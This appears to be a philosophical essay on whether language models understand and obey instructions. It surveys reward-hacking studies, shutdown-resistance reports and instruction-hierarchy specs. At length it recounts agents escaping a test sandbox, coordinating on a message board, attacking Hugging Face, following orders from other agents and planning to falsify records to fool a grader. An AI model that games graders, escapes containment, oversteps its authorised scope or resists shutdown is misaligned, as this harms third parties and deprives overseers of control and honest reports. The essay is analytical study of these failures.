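Briggs and Scheutz's robot could say why it refused an order, but engineers had written its explanations in advance. A *language model*, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, composes its own explanations. If someone asks one to plan a delivery by route B, it can restate the order, ask whether she knows about the roadworks, or decline and give a reason. Many language models can also act, for example by running programs or operating websites, and people usually call those models agents.

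The renaming argument is weaker for language models, because it relied on the follower in Hornig and Mirsky's game knowing nothing about words. A language model has learned a lot from text about orders, bosses and excuses before anyone gives it an instruction. If its designers replace "please don't" with "feel free to", it may behave differently even if its rewards stay the same. That would show that the words affect its behavior, but not that it understands them as an instruction.

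### Words in the prompt, points from the grader

Training usually starts by giving the model part of a text and adjusting the model to make the word that came next more probable. Given a letter of complaint, the resulting model may continue the letter instead of answering it. Developers then train it on examples of helpful replies and apply reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply or attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For conversations, the grader is often a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. For programming tasks, the grader may just run tests.

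The instruction and the score therefore reach the model separately, and they can conflict. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts names and says not to touch the tests. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, a working program earns 1 point, and so does a broken program with doctored tests. If honest attempts earn the point 40% of the time and doctoring the tests earns it 95% of the time, training favours doctoring. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: scoring well without doing the task as its designers intended.

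OpenAI describes a real case in a technical report on an incident in July 2026. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It got hold of the hidden original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. The case shows that training can strengthen the habit of departing from an instruction, even one in plain English. As Turner would point out, it doesn't show that the model was aiming at reward.

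### Whose instruction comes first

A language model, like the household robot at the front door, often receives instructions from several sources at once. The company that trained it sets some rules, another company builds a product on it and adds more, and a user types a request. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then the developer of the product, then the user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that each policy and each instruction has a level of authority, and that when they conflict, the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of the higher one. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a safety rule that no user can override takes priority. If a user asks the model to make fun of him, his request generally overrides OpenAI's policy against abuse, because OpenAI has given that policy a low level of authority. So the ranking doesn't depend only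 on who is speaking, since OpenAI can leave a matter to the user, as the father could let his daughter decide about the door.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out these rules, also lists ways an assistant could pursue the wrong goal. For example, the assistant might delete all of a user's files when told to "clean up my desktop", or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. Both are serious failures, but neither has to be disobedience. In the first case, the assistant misunderstood its instructor, and in the second, it took orders from somebody who wasn't entitled to give them. Ranking instructions by source helps with the second failure but not the first, because there the user was entitled to give the order.

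Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses a looser ranking. It says Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users, but that this isn't a strict hierarchy. Claude should treat a business roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow reasonable instructions even if the business gives no reasons. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would probably assume the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow it. This resembles Hart's content-independent reason, except that the instruction has to be one that a legitimate business might plausibly give. Claude may also refuse, as a conscientious objector, if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously wrong.

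These documents describe what the developers want, and models don't always comply. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks, where instructions from different sources either agreed or conflicted. All the models did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. It also doesn't measure how often the models disobeyed, because a model that follows the user against the developer may have recognised the developer's instruction and overridden it, or may have treated all the text as one long request.

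### Asking the model whether it broke an instruction

Researchers can investigate this in a new way with language models, by asking them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did so in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its researchers had found models raising their scores by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the task. In one case, a model that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the timing so that the program only looked fast. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, the model said it wasn't.

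The model's answer shows that it could tell its action didn't match the request, which rules out one innocent explanation, that it failed to understand the words. But it answered after the event, and a model can recognise a violation when asked about it without having considered it at the time, just as a driver who wasn't thinking about the speed limit can still say afterwards what it was.

A case that METR reported later is better evidence. According to *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a forum essay, Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of the credits it needed for a task and found free computing power online, although it recognised while working that this violated the task's instructions. It went on to pass the task. On this account, the model departed from an instruction that it understood.

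In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that whether an action breaks an instruction can matter to a model's training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

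The researchers then repeated the training with an extra line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The actions and rewards were much the same in both versions. The main difference was that the model had permission to cheat, which changed what it learned about how to behave in other settings.

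The model evidently distinguishes cheating with permission from cheating without it. One explanation is that it represents what its instructor has allowed. Another is that it learned from text in which people who break rules in one place tend to break them elsewhere. Training it to cheat would then have made it act more like such a person, and permission would have removed the association between cheating and breaking other rules. The second explanation still requires the model to detect that a rule has been broken, but not that the rule was addressed to it.

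### When the instructions are unclear

Apparent disobedience can come from the instructor's wording. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), pointed out that the models had been told both to complete the problems and to let the shutdown happen, and that it wasn't clear which took priority. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority, the models they tested complied.

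Under the original wording, a model that kept working may have been following what it took to be its main instruction. That would make it a poor judge of priorities, like a builder who finishes a wall after the site has closed because the foreman told him to finish it. But ambiguity may not explain every case. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), a later Palisade paper, reported that some models interfered with shutdown even when their instructions explicitly told them not to.

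Wording has large effects in other tests too. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios. The models showed varying degrees of behaviour resembling reward hacking, and this behaviour was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. That sensitivity is hard to interpret, because an obedient agent should be sensitive to its instructions. If a model stops cheating because the new prompt forbids it, that is evidence of obedience. But if it stops because the same rule now appears in a different order or in politer language, it is responding to features of the text that don't change what the instructor said.

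### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a target program and prove it by retrieving a secret code. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Some of them got out, found each other and set up a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these 700 ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

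According to METR, the instructions were clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach. But some tasks couldn't be done that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A person given an impossible instruction would normally report that it can't be done, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot does. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the bounds. OpenAI attributes part of this to training, in which some tasks were also impossible by accident and agents were sometimes rewarded for getting round the obstacle. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that this behaviour had become more common as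 the run went on.

METR had other AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A model of this kind writes out its reasoning before it acts, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
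| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR warns that it didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the interest in the scorer fits the rest of its account. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes without using the specified weakness. They didn't hand them in because they believed a grader would read the records of their work and fail anyone who had got the code in the wrong way. Much of what they did afterwards, including the attack, was meant to help them fool this grader. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the code.

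The instruction to use the specified weakness therefore had a large effect on what the agents did. An agent that hadn't registered it would have submitted the code and stopped. These agents worked hard to appear to have followed it, and they could do that only by tracking what it required and how their own conduct fell short. But they seem to have treated it as information about the scoring, just as the floor-polishing robot took account of a stop order when somebody was likely to penalise it for carrying on.

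### Was it a reasonable attempt?

Some commentators thought the agents had just done their job. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook: "The model here was doing what it was asked". The essay argues that the agents violated both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. It relies on the published ExploitGym prompts, under which the final exploit must make meaningful use of the given weakness and an unrelated technique doesn't count.

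In a forum debate about the essay, an opponent answered that these words restrict only the exploit the agent hands in, not how the agent may find it. Programmers routinely look up other people's solutions, the opponent argued, so an agent that searched elsewhere and came back with an exploit of the right kind would have complied with the literal wording.

Nobody can read an instructor's mind, so following the spirit of an instruction can only mean making a reasonable attempt at what the instructor intended. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't need to add that the helper shouldn't break into another company's computers. That limit is less obvious when the task is itself hacking. And if the test is meant to discover the most alarming things a model can do, an agent that held back might seem to defeat the purpose. The opponent made this argument as a devil's advocate and didn't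 claim that the agents had actually read their instructions this way.

METR's findings suggest that the agents hadn't made a reasonable but mistaken attempt to do what their instructor had in mind. Such an attempt requires an agent to believe that it is doing what was intended. In the 10 to 30 transcripts METR searched for this, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone who thinks she has done what she was asked has nothing to disguise, so the effort to fake the records also counts against this defence.

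The defence does bring out a difference between the agents' two offences. An agent that got its code by another route and planned to disguise this was preparing to break an instruction from OpenAI. Nobody had authorised the attack on Hugging Face, but that isn't quite the same as an instruction forbidding it. Similarly, the worst wrong done by the robot that took a plank from the neighbour's fence was to the neighbour. In doing so, the robot doesn't seem to have disobeyed the contractor, unless the contractor had also told it to stay in the yard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* does say that an assistant should never overstep by pursuing unstated goals but, as the essay points out, OpenAI hasn't said whether it meant this research model to follow that document.

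A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed the email as a form of deception. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. It found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Orders from other agents

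The agents also gave one another orders. One agent with a large budget for its task sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that came from this agent. The agents also developed commands, such as HOLD and VETO, for actions that affected everybody.

Some of these orders were against the interests of the agents that carried them out. Coordinators looked for agents willing to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks but would help the others learn about the scorer. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have given in, citing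 fairness, its commitment and the benefit to the group. METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

The word "obey" in a chain of thought or a paper's title doesn't prove that an agent is obeying. But this agent's reasoning does look like that of someone who has been given an order. It knew who wanted what from it, had a motive to refuse, and went ahead partly because somebody had assigned it the job. If it was obeying, it was obeying the wrong instructor, because OpenAI hadn't given the coordinator any authority and would have forbidden the purpose of most of the work. The household robot would make a similar mistake if it took the daughter's orders about the front door.

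OpenAI attributes this behavior to training its models to cooperate through an official tool that lets one agent delegate work to others. It says this habit spread to channels nobody had approved. METR likewise thinks the agents may have interpreted the requests on the board as instructions. So the agents may have learned to take orders from other agents without learning to check whether those agents had the authority to give them.

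After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several agents began to sign their messages with a cryptographic code that others could check. METR found at least 19 agents that had published keys, and 429 signed messages. One agent reserved its signature for important commands. Recipients didn't always check signatures, and at least one acted on a signed order without verifying it. A signature doesn't entitle anyone to give orders, but an agent that requires one before acting distinguishes the content of an order from its source. Neither the floor-polishing robot nor the delivery robot in Milli and colleagues' model has to make that distinction.

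### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasons may not be its actual reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases. In the rest, its written reasoning reached the hinted answer another way, which would have misled a reader about why the model chose it.

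When an agent writes that it will carry on because its peers are doing so, it might be reporting its reason accurately, or it might be producing text that tends to come before carrying on. There is some reason to think that the agents in the July incident weren't deliberately misstating their reasons. They tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the grader wouldn't read. Their stated reasons could still be wrong, since even sincere people are often wrong about their own motives.

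The transcripts contained far too much text for METR's three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once left out that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

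This objection applies less to an agent's actions than to its writing. The agents' attempts to fake compliance are evidence that they had registered the instruction, whatever they wrote about it, because it is hard to see why else they would have faked it.

### Understanding or a learned pattern?

Someone could accept all these facts and still deny that language models understand instructions. The models were trained on many exchanges in which one person gives an order and another carries it out, questions it or makes excuses. Reinforcement learning then strengthened whichever of these patterns scored well. A model that restates an order, or says that it shouldn't have broken it, is producing the sort of sentence people produce in that position. The effects of small changes in wording fit this reading, and so does the spread of the delegation habit beyond the tool it was trained with.

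This explains why the models have their abilities, but, as with Wittgenstein's soldiers and pupils, having been trained doesn't rule out understanding. We could show that a model lacks understanding only if its patterns broke down where a person's understanding would not, and they sometimes do. A model does worse than a competent clerk when it loses track of which of two instructions ranks higher, or acts differently because a sentence has been moved.

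However, the July agents applied an instruction to situations that its author can't have foreseen. They worked out what evidence would make it look as though they had used the specified weakness, which of their past actions gave them away, and which agents could still hope to pass. If this is a learned pattern, the pattern includes what the instruction says and how it applies to the agent itself. To predict their behaviour well, an observer who took Dennett's intentional stance would have to assume that they knew what OpenAI had told them to do.

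The first of the four conditions for obeying can be checked by counting, and models meet it on many tasks and fail it on others. There is good evidence that models meet the second. OpenAI found that the research models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. OpenAI changed both together, so this doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. The Google DeepMind experiment provides clearer evidence because the wording alone determined whether the models allowed the shutdown.

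The evidence for the third, recognising an instruction as an instruction, is strong for some models in some situations. Disobeying requires no more than this, so it seems fair to say that some models have disobeyed. Opus 4.6 is one example, if the account of its reasoning is right. Many of the July agents probably disobeyed too, at least where they worked to get round the rule about the specified weakness.

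The fourth condition, acting because someone said so, is much harder to establish, because a model that acts to follow instructions and one that acts to get a good score will usually do the same thing. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained models further on invented documents about what the grader rewards. In these documents, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of the user or the developer. The researchers then counted how often the models followed each side's preferences. If a model does something because the user asked, changing its beliefs about the grader shouldn't change what it does.

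The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at intermediate stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader, and tended to do so more as training went on. This suggests that Turner's doubts about whether trained agents pursue reward don't apply to every model. But the versions were unfinished, and further training might have changed what they acted on.

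Harmful requests pose the same problem in reverse. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes *harmful compliance*, in which a model does something harmful because a user asked for it, from cases where the model pursues motives of its own. A model that complies in this way has conformed when it should have refused, and it looks like the obedient soldier of many moral arguments. But it may be carrying out the request only because graders have usually rewarded helpfulness. To find out, a researcher would have to convince the model that the grader would prefer a refusal, then see whether it still did what the user said.
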